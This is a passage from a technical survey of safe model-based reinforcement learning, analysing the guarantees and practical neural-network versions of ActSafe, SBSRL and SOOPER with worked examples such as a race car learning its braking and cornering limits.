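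The equilibrium can fall well short of what is really safe. For example, a robot may be on an icy slope with firm ground above 0 m and a drop 10 m down. A step uphill moves it from position p to f(p), after it slides back part of the way. The true net gain is 1 − p/5 metres between 0 and 5 m, so at 5 m the robot just holds its place. Between 5 and 10 m the grip improves again, and the net gain is p/5 − 1 metres. The robot could therefore be anywhere on the slope and avoid the drop by stepping uphill.

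Suppose the agent knows that L = 1.5 is large enough and has explored down to position z. At z + x, the worst plausible next position is f(z) + 1.5x. This position lies within the extended zone if x is at most twice the net gain measured at z. Starting from z = 1, the boundary moves to 2.6, 3.6, 4.1 and 4.5 m, and it approaches 5 m without passing it. At 5 m the measured net gain is zero, and the data are consistent with a robot sliding away if it goes one centimetre further down.

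A tighter constant speeds this up. With the true value, L = 1.2, the boundary reaches 5 m in one round, but it still stops there. If L is too small, the agent may rule out the true next state and treat dangerous positions as safe.

Yang and colleagues note that the agent cannot reach pairs outside the equilibrium zone unless it learns of further continuity properties. On the ice, it would help to know that the grip changes smoothly from place to place, or to have a second safe starting point below 5 m. Their framework permits a second starting point because it assumes that someone can start the system in any state.

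## Enlarging the safe set until it holds a near-optimal policy

An agent can satisfy every safety theorem so far by running its seed policy forever, even if that policy only keeps the car parked. A useful guarantee must therefore also bound the gap between the agent's reward and that of the best policy it could safely have learned.

Two common measures of this shortfall are simple regret, the gap between the best policy and the one the agent settles on at the end, and cumulative regret, the sum of the gaps over all episodes. An agent that spends 1,000 episodes on tests that earn no reward can still have a simple regret of zero, but its cumulative regret includes the gap from every one of them. ActSafe and SBSRL have bounds on simple regret, and SOOPER has one on cumulative regret.

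### How a reward-seeking agent gets stuck

Suppose the race car can reach its goal by two routes. The long route takes 10 seconds and is safe. The short cut takes 6 seconds, but at its end the car has to stop from 3 m/s within 1 m. The agent knows only that the brakes deliver between 4 and 6 m/s². At 4 m/s² the car needs 1.13 m to stop, so the short cut is unsafe under the worst plausible model and the agent is not allowed to try it. The brakes actually deliver 5 m/s², which stops the car in 0.9 m, so the short cut is safe.

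An agent that always picks the certified policy with the highest reward drives the long way at full speed in every episode. It never brakes hard, so it learns nothing about the brakes, and after 1,000 episodes it is still driving the long way. A hard stop on open floor might narrow the range of possible braking decelerations to between 4.8 and 5.2 m/s². The worst-case stopping distance would then be 0.94 m, and the agent could certify the short cut. This agent never makes that stop because it would add a second to the drive.

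In ordinary reinforcement learning, the usual solution to this is optimism, where the agent assumes the best plausible model and acts on it. An optimistic car would assume brakes of 6 m/s² and try the short cut, and it would either arrive early or learn that its brakes are worse. Under a safety constraint, the car isn't allowed to try the short cut. The fastest policy it is allowed to run is still the long way without a test, because the test adds a second under every plausible model. Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible model at random and acts on it, fails for the same reason. As and colleagues credit this observation to the 2015 paper on SafeOpt.

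So the algorithm must make the agent collect data even when they earn no reward. ActSafe explores in a separate phase, SBSRL constrains the agent to a minimum amount of exploration, and SOOPER gives it a bonus for exploring.

### How model error becomes an error in cost or reward

All three proofs use a simulation lemma, which bounds the difference between a policy's cost in a model and its cost on the real machine. In the form that As and colleagues prove, every model f that is still plausible after n episodes satisfies

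$$|J_c(\pi,f)-J_c(\pi,f^*)| \;\le\; \frac{T\,C_{\max}(1+\sqrt{d_s})\,\beta_n}{\sigma_w}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,f^*}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\right],$$

where the norm combines the uncertainties of the d_s state coordinates. The same bound holds for the reward, with R_max, the largest reward per step, in place of C_max.

The proof reuses the argument that gave the distance D between two policies, this time to compare the model with the real dynamics. It replaces the model with the real dynamics one step at a time, and each replacement shifts the centre of the next state's distribution by an amount proportional to β_n σ_n.

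The expectation is over the states the policy visits, so the agent only needs to know the dynamics in those states. For the short cut, it needs to know the brakes well but doesn't need to know how the car behaves in reverse.

With T = 50, C_max = 1, d_s = 4, β = 11.5 and σ_w = 0.1, the factor in front is 17,250, so predicting the cost to within 1 requires the uncertainty summed over the episode to be below 0.00006. If each step visits an input unrelated to the others, a Gaussian process with k(z, z) = 1 needs about 30 billion measurements at each of the 50 inputs to reach that level.

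### Explore first, then exploit

ActSafe's expansion phase ignores the task. In each episode the agent looks for the safe policy that would visit the most uncertain inputs:

$$\max_{\pi\in\mathcal{S}_n}\;\max_{f\in\mathcal{M}_n}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,a_t)\|\right].$$

The agent also chooses the plausible model f under which following the policy leads to the most uncertainty. After n\* episodes, it picks the policy in S_n with the highest worst-case reward over the plausible models.

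The theorem compares this policy with a reachable set. Starting from the seed S_0, define

$$\mathcal{R}_H = \mathcal{R}_{H-1}\cup\{\pi : J_c(\pi',f^*)+D(\pi,\pi')\le d-\varepsilon \ \text{ for some } \pi'\in\mathcal{R}_{H-1}\}, \qquad \mathcal{R}_0=\mathcal{S}_0 .$$

This is ActSafe's rule for adding policies, except that the true cost replaces the pessimistic cost and the budget shrinks by ε. R_H therefore contains the policies an agent could certify as safe in H rounds if it could predict costs to within ε.

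As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy earns at most ε less than the best policy in R_H, provided that

$$\frac{n^*}{\Gamma_{n^*}\,\beta_{n^*}^4}\;\ge\;\frac{(H+1)\,T^6\,C^4}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{d_s\,\sigma_0^2}{\ln(1+\sigma_0^2/\sigma_w^2)},$$

where σ_0 is the model's standard deviation before any data and C collects several constants.

The proof starts from the fact that the agent always runs the most uncertain safe policy it can find. Uncertainty never rises and the safe set never shrinks. After N episodes, the uncertainty left in any policy that was safe at the start is therefore at most about the average over those N episodes. The information gain limits the sum of the squared uncertainties, so this average falls like 1/√N. The simulation lemma turns it into a bound on the error in cost and reward, which is at most

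$$T^3C^2\beta^2\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma}{N}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{d_s}\,\sigma_0}{\sqrt{\ln(1+\sigma_0^2/\sigma_w^2)}} .$$

Once this is below ε, the pessimistic cost of every policy in the old safe set exceeds its true cost by at most ε. The agent can then add every policy that one round of expanding the reachable set would add. It repeats this H times, then collects data for one more period to make the reward estimates accurate too, which gives the factor H + 1.

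The error contains three factors of T. One comes from adding up uncertainty over the steps. The simulation lemma contributes the second when it converts uncertainty into cost, and the third because the agent plans its exploration in an optimistic model instead of the real world. The error therefore scales as T³/√N, so the N needed to reach a given error grows as T⁶.

### The size of the bound

The constant C differs between the theorem and its proof. In the theorem, C = (1 + √d_s) max{C_max, R_max, σ_0}. In the appendix, As and colleagues divide this by σ_w, as the simulation lemma requires. The bound contains C⁴, so the printed bound is too small by a factor of 1/σ_w⁴, or 10,000 at σ_w = 0.1.

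The table uses ε = 1, d_s = 4, C_max = R_max = σ_0 = 1 and a single expansion, H = 1. It also fixes Γ at 50 and β at 11.5, although both grow with the number of episodes.

| Factor | T = 50 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| T⁶ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁸ |
| (1 + √d_s)⁴ | 81 | 81 |
| 1/σ_w⁴, missing from the theorem | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |
| H + 1 | 2 | 2 |
| d_s σ_0²/ln(1 + σ_0²/σ_w²) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Γβ⁴ | 8.7 × 10⁵ | 8.7 × 10⁵ |
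| Episodes n\* | 1.9 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10³⁰ |

One expansion of the safe set takes 1.9 × 10²² episodes of 50 steps, or about 500 trillion years at 60 steps a second. For a safe policy of cost 20, that expansion changes a constant action by 0.00016. Moving the action by 1 in equal increments takes 6,263 expansions and about 6 × 10²⁵ episodes.

Holding Γ constant may even be optimistic, because β² is roughly proportional to Γ, so Γβ⁴ grows like Γ³. For the squared-exponential kernel with five inputs, this is (ln N)¹⁸, which, ignoring constants, is larger than N until N reaches about 10³⁴. For Matérn kernels, Γ grows like a power of N, and if that power is one third or more, there may be no n\* that satisfies the condition. For SBSRL, Vignola and colleagues explicitly make the necessary assumption that Γ³ grows more slowly than the number of observations.

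The bound is a very loose upper limit on the number of episodes the agent needs. The Gaussian-process experiments on ActSafe used ten episodes of exploration. The theorem shows that expansion finishes in finite time, and its bound grows at least fourfold when ε is halved. The bound is too loose to set a training schedule, so a user has to choose n\* by experiment.

The exploration phase is also inefficient in practice, because the agent reduces uncertainty everywhere in the safe set, including places irrelevant to the goal. The bound on simple regret does not limit how low the reward can be during this phase.

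### Exploration as a constraint

SBSRL has no separate phase. In each episode, the agent maximises the reward predicted by its mean model μ_n under two constraints:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi,\mu_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,f_n^i)\le d-\Delta_\zeta \ \text{ for all } i, \qquad J_\sigma(\pi,\mu_n)\ge\kappa_n .$$

The constraint on J_c is the safety check on the sampled models f_n^i, with the margin Δ_ζ for sampling error. The constraint on J_σ sets a minimum amount of new information, measured as the expected sum of ‖σ_n‖ over an episode simulated with the mean model. If the policy with the highest reward already meets this minimum, the constraint changes nothing. Otherwise the agent gives up some reward to meet it, for instance by adding a hard stop on open floor.

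Vignola and colleagues set the threshold to

$$\kappa_n=\frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma_w}{2\,G_{\max}\,T\,\beta_n},$$

where G_max is the larger of C_max and R_max. Their version of the simulation lemma bounds the error between the real machine and any sampled model by 2G_max Tβ_n/σ_w times J_σ. A policy with J_σ below κ_n therefore has an error below ε. Unlike the version used for ActSafe, this one lets the agent compute the uncertainty in its own model.

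Because of this threshold, the agent also stops exploring once no policy satisfies both constraints. If the model is well-calibrated, the seed always passes the safety check, so the agent must have stopped because no certified policy meets the exploration constraint. It can then predict the cost and reward of every certified policy to within ε, so it drops the exploration constraint and returns the certified policy with the highest predicted reward.

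The theorem covers safe policies that are connected to a seed policy, meaning that they can be changed continuously into it while the true cost stays at or below d − ξ, where ξ is any number larger than ε + Δ_ζ. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, SBSRL stops after a finite number of episodes, and its final policy earns at most ε less than the best connected policy. If ε = 1, Δ_ζ = 5 and the budget d is 25, ξ must exceed 6, so the comparison covers only policies with a cost below 19. Safety and near-optimality together depend on three events that can each fail with probability δ, so both hold with probability at least 1 − 3δ.

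The proof relies on the restriction to connected policies, which can be reached from the seed along a continuous path of policies whose true cost is at most d − ξ. After the algorithm stops, the agent knows the costs of policies along this path to within ε, as long as they pass the safety check. Their cost under every sampled model is then at most d − ξ + ε, which is strictly below the limit of d − Δ_ζ. Uncertainty changes continuously from one policy to the next, so a policy slightly further along also passes. There can't be a first policy that fails, so the whole path is in the safe set. This argument doesn't need to count expansions, and SBSRL's bound has no factor H + 1.

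Vignola and colleagues state the required number of episodes as a constant times Γ³/ε². ActSafe's bound has the same rate, since β⁴ grows like Γ². The constant still contains the T⁶ and 1/σ_w⁴ factors. With the numbers from the table, the explicit formula in the appendix gives about 6 × 10²¹ episodes, a third of ActSafe's figure for one expansion. SBSRL's advantage grows with distance from the seed, because its figure covers all connected policies.

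With the theoretical threshold κ, the exploration constraint would rarely have any effect. For ε = 1 and T = 50, κ is about 0.00009, whereas a policy's uncertainty before any data is collected is 100. A car that repeated the same long detour would meet the constraint for about 13 billion episodes, or 350 years of driving, before it had to try anything else. Users have to raise the threshold far above its theoretical value, which weakens the guarantee on the final reward in proportion. Vignola and colleagues suggest that a larger threshold may speed up convergence in practice but make the final policy less exact.

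### Planning with the fallback in mind

Wendl and colleagues object that an agent which explores first has to learn a policy unrelated to its task. SOOPER instead optimises a single objective in every episode. It plans in the learned model without a safety constraint. A simulated episode ends when the running total Φ_t, defined in the previous section, reaches d, which is when the fallback would take over on the real machine. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would earn from there.

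Suppose the fallback would earn at least 4 from the state where the switch occurs, and an unsupervised policy could earn 10. The planner counts only 4 from that state for a policy that triggers the switch, so it favors policies that get further without triggering it. Since no constraint remains, standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve the problem. The planner must track the accumulated cost because the switch depends on it.

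To the reward r̃ of this planning problem, SOOPER adds a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\max_\pi\; J_{\tilde r}(\pi,\mu_n)+\big(\lambda_{\text{explore}}+\lambda_{\text{expand}}\big)\,J_\sigma(\pi,\mu_n).$$

Here J_r̃ and J_σ are the expected discounted sums of r̃ and ‖σ_n‖ over an episode simulated with the mean model. The weight λ_explore adds the usual optimism about reward. The weight λ_expand makes up for the reward the agent loses when an uncertain model triggers the fallback too early. In the car example, a hard stop is worthwhile if the bonus for learning about the brakes outweighs the lost second. As the uncertainty shrinks, the bonus shrinks too, and the agent stops testing the brakes. Vignola and colleagues point out that such weights need careful tuning in practice, and that a poor choice makes the agent explore too much or too little.

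The regret theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(N)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi^*,f^*)-J_r(\bar\pi_n,f^*)\big)\;\le\;\mathcal{O}\big(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\big),$$

where π\* is the best safe policy and π̄_n is the learned policy together with any switch to the fallback. If Γ grows slowly enough, the average shortfall per episode tends to zero, so the agent can't neglect the reward for ever. For this, Γ has to grow more slowly than the seventh root of N, which rules out many Matérn kernels.

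The proof first shows that the real machine earns at least as much as the planning problem predicts under the true dynamics, because the final reward underestimates what the fallback earns. The regret then splits into a supervision loss and a planning loss. The supervision loss is the reward that even π\* would lose under the switching rule. The planning loss is the gap between the best policy for the planning problem and the one the agent found with an imperfect model. A known regret analysis for unconstrained problems (Kakade and colleagues, 2020) bounds the planning loss. For the supervision loss, Wendl and colleagues argue that the rule interrupts a safe policy only if the model's uncertainty is larger than the room left in the budget, and Markov's inequality bounds how often this happens. Both losses are then at most a multiple of the uncertainty the agent encounters, and the information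 gain limits the total over all episodes.

The 𝒪 hides a factor that can be enormous. When the rule interrupts π\*, the agent sees what the fallback does, not what π\* would have done. The proof therefore requires a fallback that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_a to its actions, so that it sometimes takes the action π\* would have taken. The hidden factor accounts for how rarely this happens and grows like exp(D_A²/(2σ_a²)), where D_A is the largest distance between two actions. For steering and throttle commands between −1 and 1, D_A² is 8. With σ_a = 0.2 the exponential is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. With σ_a = 1 it is only 55, but a fallback with that much noise would probably not drive safely.

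A more serious difficulty is that the proof needs the room left in the budget to be positive at every step, after every possible history. Wendl and colleagues derive this from the assumption that the expected cost of π\* is strictly below d, but that assumption limits only the average cost over histories. Suppose π\* earns 10, has a 10% chance of a bump that costs 30, and costs nothing otherwise. Its expected cost is 3, well below a budget of 25. After a bump, the running total is at least 30, so the fallback takes over however good the model is. If the episode then earns only 4, the average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. If no other policy does better, SOOPER loses 0.6 per episode on average, and its regret grows in proportion to N. The regret bound seems to hold only against policies whose realised cost leaves enough room for the fallback in every episode.

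### Learning without resets

The three bounds assume that someone returns the car to the start after each episode. Without resets, each action also determines where the agent can go next. An agent that drives into a dead end to take a measurement may never measure anything else, so a learning guarantee must also ensure that the agent can leave the places it explores.

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues prove in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) that their agent learns unknown dynamics to a chosen tolerance, subject to the noise, in finite time and in one continuous run, and that it stays safe with high probability. Their earlier work on exploration without resets assumed known dynamics and an unknown constraint. In the 2025 method, the agent aims for informative states under an optimistic model but carries out only plans that are safe under every plausible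 model. If uncertainty keeps it from reaching those states, it still collects data on the way. A second algorithm collects only as much data as a near-optimal policy needs.

Vignola and colleagues describe this as related to their own exploration constraint within model predictive control, so the agent has to plan while it moves.

### Safe policies out of reach

None of these results guarantees that the agent will find the best safe policy overall. Suppose each policy holds a fixed steering angle, and the tyres stand straight ahead. Steering left or right avoids them, and right is quicker, but every angle in between causes a crash with a cost of 200. If the seed policy steers left, no continuous path of safe policies connects it to the policies that steer right, so SBSRL's theorem doesn't cover the quicker route. ActSafe can't reach that route in small steps either. SBSRL may still certify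 it if data from the left also determine the dynamics on the right, but this isn't guaranteed.

The margins ε and ξ can also separate groups of safe policies. The policies connecting two groups may be safe at a cost of 24, but an agent that must keep its cost below 19 can't use them. A more accurate model and more samples can therefore connect groups that looked separate.

SOOPER's reach depends instead on its fallback. It can't guarantee reaching policies that pass through states from which the fallback would use up the budget. But if the fallback can brake and park from either side of the tyres, the agent may explore the right-hand route even though the angles in between crash. A user can extend the reach of any of the three methods with prior knowledge, for instance with a seed on each side of the tyres or a fallback that handles more situations.

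The expected-cost budget would allow a much cruder way to reach disconnected policies. Suppose the seed policy costs 5, an episode has 1,000 steps with a cost of at most 1 each, and d = 25. In each episode, the agent runs an arbitrary untested policy with probability 2% and the seed otherwise. The expected cost is at most 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 24.9. This needs no model, and the agent would eventually try every policy on a finite list, connected or not. None of the three methods explores this way, and an operator who cares about individual crashes wouldn't want them to.

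## What the neural-network versions keep and drop

Most of the experiments with ActSafe, SBSRL and SOOPER, including those on the race car, use neural networks in place of the Gaussian process. Vignola and colleagues call their network version an empirical heuristic that "does not inherit the GP theorems". According to As and colleagues, their results extend to other well-calibrated models, so an ensemble of networks could replace the Gaussian process if its error bars contained the true dynamics everywhere and in every episode. None of the three papers proves this for its ensemble, and the network versions also change several other premises.

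### ActSafe with camera images

ActSafe's practical version learns from images. Yarden As and colleagues tested it mainly on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, with episodes of 1,000 steps, a budget of d = 25 and 5 million training steps.

1. The agent collects 200,000 steps of data, or 200 episodes, during which safety violations don't count. This is the warm-up.
2. It fits an ensemble of recurrent state-space models to all the data so far. Each model compresses the images into a vector, the latent state, and learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action.
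3. It simulates its policy with these models. At each simulated step, every model predicts the next latent state, and the variance of the predictions gives σ_n. The simulation continues from one of the predictions, chosen at random.
4. It adds λ‖σ_n‖ to the cost of each simulated step, so a policy that leads to places where the models disagree looks more costly. In the exploration phase, ‖σ_n‖ also serves as the reward.
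5. It improves the policy, itself a neural network, using an optimiser that tries to keep the penalised cost below the budget.
6. It runs the policy, adds the new data and goes back to step 2. After a set number of episodes, the task's reward replaces the exploration reward.

On one task, in which a cart has to swing up a pole, the exploration phase lasted 1,000 episodes (a million steps), whereas the theorem requires about 10³⁰ episodes.

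The last phase also differs from the one in the theorem, where the agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward. In the practical version, the agent picks the policy with the highest reward under the most favourable plausible model, because it is still learning at that stage. This doesn't affect safety, since the cost constraint stays pessimistic.

In step 4, As and colleagues write the penalised cost with a discount factor, but the budget of 25 applies to the undiscounted total, which could mislead an implementer. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 0.25 at every step has a discounted total of 25 but an undiscounted total of 250 over 1,000 steps. The matching budget for the discounted cost would be 2.5, but only if the cost is spread evenly over the episode.

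### Choosing λ without a theorem

The theory does give a value for λ. In SOOPER's safety theorem, Wendl and colleagues set it to

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_s})\,\beta_N}{\sigma_w},$$

where C̄ is the larger of C_max and the bound on the kernel. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, d_s = 4, β = 11.5 and σ_w = 0.1, λ is about 34,000. A disagreement of just 0.000007 at every step would then use up a discounted budget of 25. An ensemble also has no β_N to put into the formula, so someone has to choose the number.

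In the method of As and colleagues, λ is a setting to tune. They cite a 2020 result by Yu and colleagues, from offline reinforcement learning, that the penalised cost is an upper bound on the true cost for a suitable λ. But to find such a value, a user has to try several and watch for violations. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine it is the kind of trial and error that safe exploration is meant to avoid.

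A value of λ that works on one task may not work on the next, because λ converts disagreement into cost and the size of the disagreement depends on the units. Recording positions in centimetres instead of metres makes the disagreement in position a hundred times larger. The problem is worse for latent states because training determines their scale. Doubling every latent coordinate, and adjusting the rest of the network to match, doubles the disagreement without changing the predicted images. The same λ can therefore produce a different degree of caution in another training run, or later in the same one.

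### Five networks in place of a confidence set

SBSRL's network version needs no λ. It simulates the policy in each network and requires the cost to stay within the budget in every one. Vignola and colleagues used five networks in all the network experiments and 30 sampled functions in the Gaussian-process experiments. Their theorem requires enough samples for at least one to lie within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. Suppose a function drawn from the prior for one state coordinate has a 1% chance of staying within ζ of the prior mean. With four coordinates, all of them do so only once in 100 million draws. The truth may also differ from the prior mean, so with B = 1 and δ = 0.05 the theorem requires about 2.2 billion samples.

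At best, the true dynamics and the five networks would be six independent draws from the same distribution. The true cost of a policy fixed in advance would then be equally likely to take any rank among the six costs, so it would exceed all five predictions one time in six. This would happen 5% of the time with 19 networks and about 3% with 30.

But the agent chooses its policy by searching for one that earns a high reward and is predicted to be safe by all five networks, so it tends to find policies whose cost the networks underestimate. Suppose that 1,000 candidate policies all have a true cost of 30, above the limit of 25, and that each network's prediction for each policy has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. The chance that one network predicts a cost below 25 for a given policy is 16%, and the chance that all five do is 0.01%. The chance that at least one of the 1,000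 unsafe policies passes is then about 10%, and with 100,000 candidates it is almost certain. Real errors are similar for similar policies, so the search has fewer independent chances, but an optimiser also tries a great many policies. The Gaussian-process theorem avoids the problem because its calibration event covers all policies at once.

Adding networks helps only against errors that the networks don't share. The car in the earlier example has taken corners of 5 m radius at up to 5 m/s, where the sideways acceleration follows v²/5. Networks built from the common piecewise-linear units continue in roughly straight lines beyond their data. The curve has a slope of 2 at 5 m/s, so a typical network predicts 5 + 2 × 3 = 11 m/s² at 8 m/s. If the five networks have slopes of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, their predictions range from 10.4 to 11.6 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.42. The true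 value is 5 m/s², 14 standard deviations from their mean. All five networks predict that the car will hold the corner, as would fifty with similar slopes, so the policy passes SBSRL's test.

With a suitable kernel, a Gaussian process's σ_n returns to its prior value far from the data, so the model's uncertainty is high at the untried speed of 8 m/s. An ensemble's spread need not grow this way, because how much the networks differ outside the data depends on their starting weights, their architecture and how long they trained.

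The penalty might still keep the car safe. A quarter turn at 8 m/s takes about a second, or 59 control steps, and a disagreement of 0.42 at each step adds up to 25. With λ slightly above 1, the agent would reject the corner even though the true value lies far outside the error bars. But if the five slopes were ten times closer together, λ would have to be above 10. Then 500 steps of ordinary driving with a disagreement of 0.01 would add up to a penalty of 50, and the agent could hardly drive at all. A user can't tell from the slow corners which case applies, because the networks fit them equally well in both.

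Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their ensemble is not guaranteed to have a member close to the truth. On a simulated cart with a pole, they found that five networks were enough, and that adding more gave a larger margin but slightly less reward. This is expected, because the highest predicted cost cannot fall as networks are added. The experiment does not show what would happen if all the networks were wrong in the same way.

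### Long simulations

ActSafe's simulation picks a random network at every step, while SBSRL simulates the whole episode with each network. Errors redrawn at each step mostly cancel, as in ActSafe's Gaussian-process simulations, so ActSafe relies on the penalty for nearly all of its pessimism. In SBSRL's simulations, errors persist through the episode, which seems better suited to machines with a constant fault.

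Both methods can miss a danger after one bad prediction. For example, the simulated car may hold the corner at 8 m/s and continue along a familiar stretch of track, where the networks agree, while the real car slides towards the tyres. The penalty adds up the disagreement along the simulated path, so it includes nothing for the states the real car passes through as it slides. The theory avoids this problem because a calibrated model would already have shown enough uncertainty in the corner, which is why the simulation lemma lets the agent measure uncertainty along the simulated path alone.

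Implementers also need to separate noise from epistemic uncertainty. In the type of ensemble that SOOPER and SBSRL use, each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance describes the noise, and the spread of the means across networks describes the epistemic uncertainty. A spread computed from randomly drawn next states also includes the noise, so it never shrinks to zero. An exploration reward based on that spread would keep sending the agent to the noisiest places.

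### Checking the error bars

Wendl and colleagues report that their ensemble's uncertainty estimates were reliable in practice. This is useful evidence for similar tasks, but the theorems also require reliable error bars at inputs the agent hasn't visited.

As and colleagues write that the agent calibrates its model on the warm-up data, and Vignola and colleagues say the same of their offline data. In both papers, calibrating means training the model on the data. Neither paper describes recalibrating the model on held-out data.

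A stricter check would hold out the edge of the data instead of a random sample. The user could train the five networks on corners below 4 m/s and test them at 5 m/s. The slope of v²/5 at 4 m/s is 1.6, so the networks would predict about 4.8 m/s² where the true value is 5. If their slopes again differ by up to 10%, the spread is 0.11 and the error is 1.8 standard deviations. A multiplier of 2 would therefore look sufficient, but the agent would need 14 at 8 m/s. The check is still worth running because it can expose an ensemble that is overconfident just outside its data. It can't reveal a change further out. Small steps between policies would limit the damage, because the agent would discover the loss of grip at 5.2 m/s instead of 8, but the penalty alone doesn't keep the steps small.

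Raising λ or adding networks makes the agent more cautious, but no formula connects either change to a probability, so none of these settings is equivalent to δ.

### Costs the agent has to learn

ActSafe assumes that the reward and the cost are known functions, "without loss of generality". This is mostly fair in the theory, since one can treat the cost as an extra coordinate of the next state, with its own error bar. But that coordinate must also satisfy the norm bound, and a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 on contact with a tyre can't, because every function in the space of a continuous kernel is continuous. ActSafe's proof also needs the cost to be Lipschitz, even when it is known, and a cost with such a jump isn't.

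SOOPER's implementation learns the reward and cost functions from data. SBSRL's implementation learns critics, networks that predict the total future reward or cost from a given state. ActSafe has no formula for the cost of a latent state, so its agent also has to predict that cost.

Learning the cost function, unlike learning the dynamics, can make an agent confident that an unseen hazard is safe. A careful driver's log contains no crashes, so every recorded cost is zero. Networks fitted to it may all predict zero cost at a tyre barrier, and the method would treat their agreement as certainty. If the cost function is known, the agent only needs to predict that the car will reach the barrier, because the function already gives the cost of a collision.

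The unsafe episodes in ActSafe's warm-up help here because they give the agent examples of harm. On the race car, where the cost is the kinetic energy lost in collisions, Vignola and colleagues set a budget of 15, which allows light contact with the tyres, so the log can contain small positive costs. But kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a collision at 3 m/s can have 36 times the cost of one at 0.5 m/s, and the network has to extrapolate the higher cost from gentle bumps.

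Small errors also matter if they all go in the same direction. A network that underestimates the cost by an average of 0.025 per step underestimates the total by 25 over 1,000 steps, which is ActSafe's entire cost budget.

### States the agent has to construct

The theorems assume that the agent observes the full state and that the next state depends only on this state and the action. On the race car, commands and measurements arrive late. If a steering command takes 50 milliseconds to act, the car responds to the command from three steps ago, so its current position, speed and latest command don't determine its next state.

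Vignola and colleagues handle delay by giving the agent a window of recent measurements and commands. Each observation has 45 numbers, covering five steps of the car's seven state coordinates and two commands. The window works as long as the total delay is shorter than five steps, or 83 milliseconds. It also makes exact Gaussian processes less practical, which is one of the paper's reasons for switching to neural networks.

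For camera images, Wendl and colleagues stack three consecutive 64 × 64 pixel frames, since a single frame doesn't show how fast anything moves. An image encoder, pretrained along with a policy under slightly different dynamics, turns the frames into a shorter vector, and the ensemble learns to predict the next vector. The encoder may drop details that were irrelevant under the old dynamics but matter under the new ones. The ensemble would then treat two different situations as the same and model the difference in outcome as noise.

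ActSafe's latent states raise a more basic difficulty. The agent keeps training its models, so the meaning of the latent coordinates changes from episode to episode and may differ between networks in the ensemble. As a result, there is no fixed function f\* for a confidence set to contain, and no norm for B to bound. Whether a policy's predicted total cost bounds its true cost is still a well-defined question, and the agent can check it by running policies, but the proofs start from the dynamics rather than from total cost.

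### Optimisers that stop early

The proofs assume that the agent finds a policy that satisfies the constraint exactly. Policies with hundreds of thousands of parameters require a gradient method, which improves the policy in small steps and may return one that does not satisfy the constraint exactly.

ActSafe uses log-barrier stochastic gradient descent (LBSGD), which Usmanova and colleagues published in 2024. A log-barrier method maximises

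$$\hat J_r(\pi) + \eta \ln\!\big(d - \hat J_c(\pi)\big),$$

where the hats mark estimates from the simulation, Ĵ_c includes the penalty, and η > 0 sets the strength of the barrier. As the cost approaches d, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity and pushes the policy back. With η = 1, the push is 0.1 per unit of cost at an estimated cost of 15 and 10 per unit at 24.9. If one more unit of cost would buy 0.5 units of reward, the two forces balance at a cost of 23, so the barrier gives up some reward in exchange for a margin.

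Every policy that LBSGD visits satisfies the constraint if the method's assumptions hold, so the agent can stop at any time. One assumption is that the estimates of the objective, the constraint and their gradients are unbiased, meaning correct on average. As and colleagues say that they cannot formally satisfy this assumption. Their estimates come from learned models, whose errors don't average out over more simulations. If the estimate of the penalised cost is 3 too low, a policy with a cost of 26 appears to have a cost of 23, and the barrier allows it.

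SBSRL instead uses an augmented Lagrangian method. As with other Lagrangian methods, the policy can break the constraint during optimization. Vignola and colleagues run a fixed number of updates between episodes, so the agent may deploy the policy while it still does.

The two papers give conflicting evidence on the augmented Lagrangian. When As and colleagues used it in place of the barrier in ActSafe, the agent broke the budget during learning, despite starting with the same warm-up data. Vignola and colleagues chose it for SBSRL because of its empirical performance, and their agents stayed within the budget. The setups differ too much to show which method is better. ActSafe learns from images and enforces one penalised constraint, while SBSRL learns from measured states and enforces a constraint for each network. With either method, the agent could simulate the finished policy once more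 before running it and keep the previous policy if the new one fails. This would require only extra computing time.

SOOPER's safety depends less on the optimiser. Its planning problem has no constraint, so a poor optimiser leads to a poor policy, but the switch to the fallback still limits the cost. The switching rule is a form of safety filter, which checks the policy's actions before they reach the machine and replaces any that fail. According to As and colleagues, filters are easy to add to any learning algorithm but can make exploration arbitrarily bad. SOOPER addresses this by accounting for the switch when it plans.

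An error in the model affects only the rule's estimate of the remaining cost. This estimate comes from a learned critic trained on simulations with the mean model and the penalty. In the example episode from the section on fallbacks, the agent switched at step 91, when the critic estimated the remaining cost at 30. If the critic had underestimated this cost by 5, the total would have been 13.4 + 0.40 × 25 = 23.4, and the new policy would have kept control.

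### Warm-up and pretrained policies

A network with random starting weights contains no information about the machine. As and colleagues consider safety impractical without prior knowledge, which the warm-up provides. The warm-up makes up 4% of the training steps, and they argue that it resembles a realistic setting in which people supervise the first data collection.

What remains of the guarantee applies only after the warm-up. If the warm-up policy incurs a cost of 100 per episode, the 200 episodes add up to 20,000, as much as the budget allows over 800 episodes. At 60 steps a second, the warm-up takes 56 minutes. This might be acceptable for a fenced-off machine that can withstand some impacts, but for a car on a public road, the warm-up would be the dangerous part.

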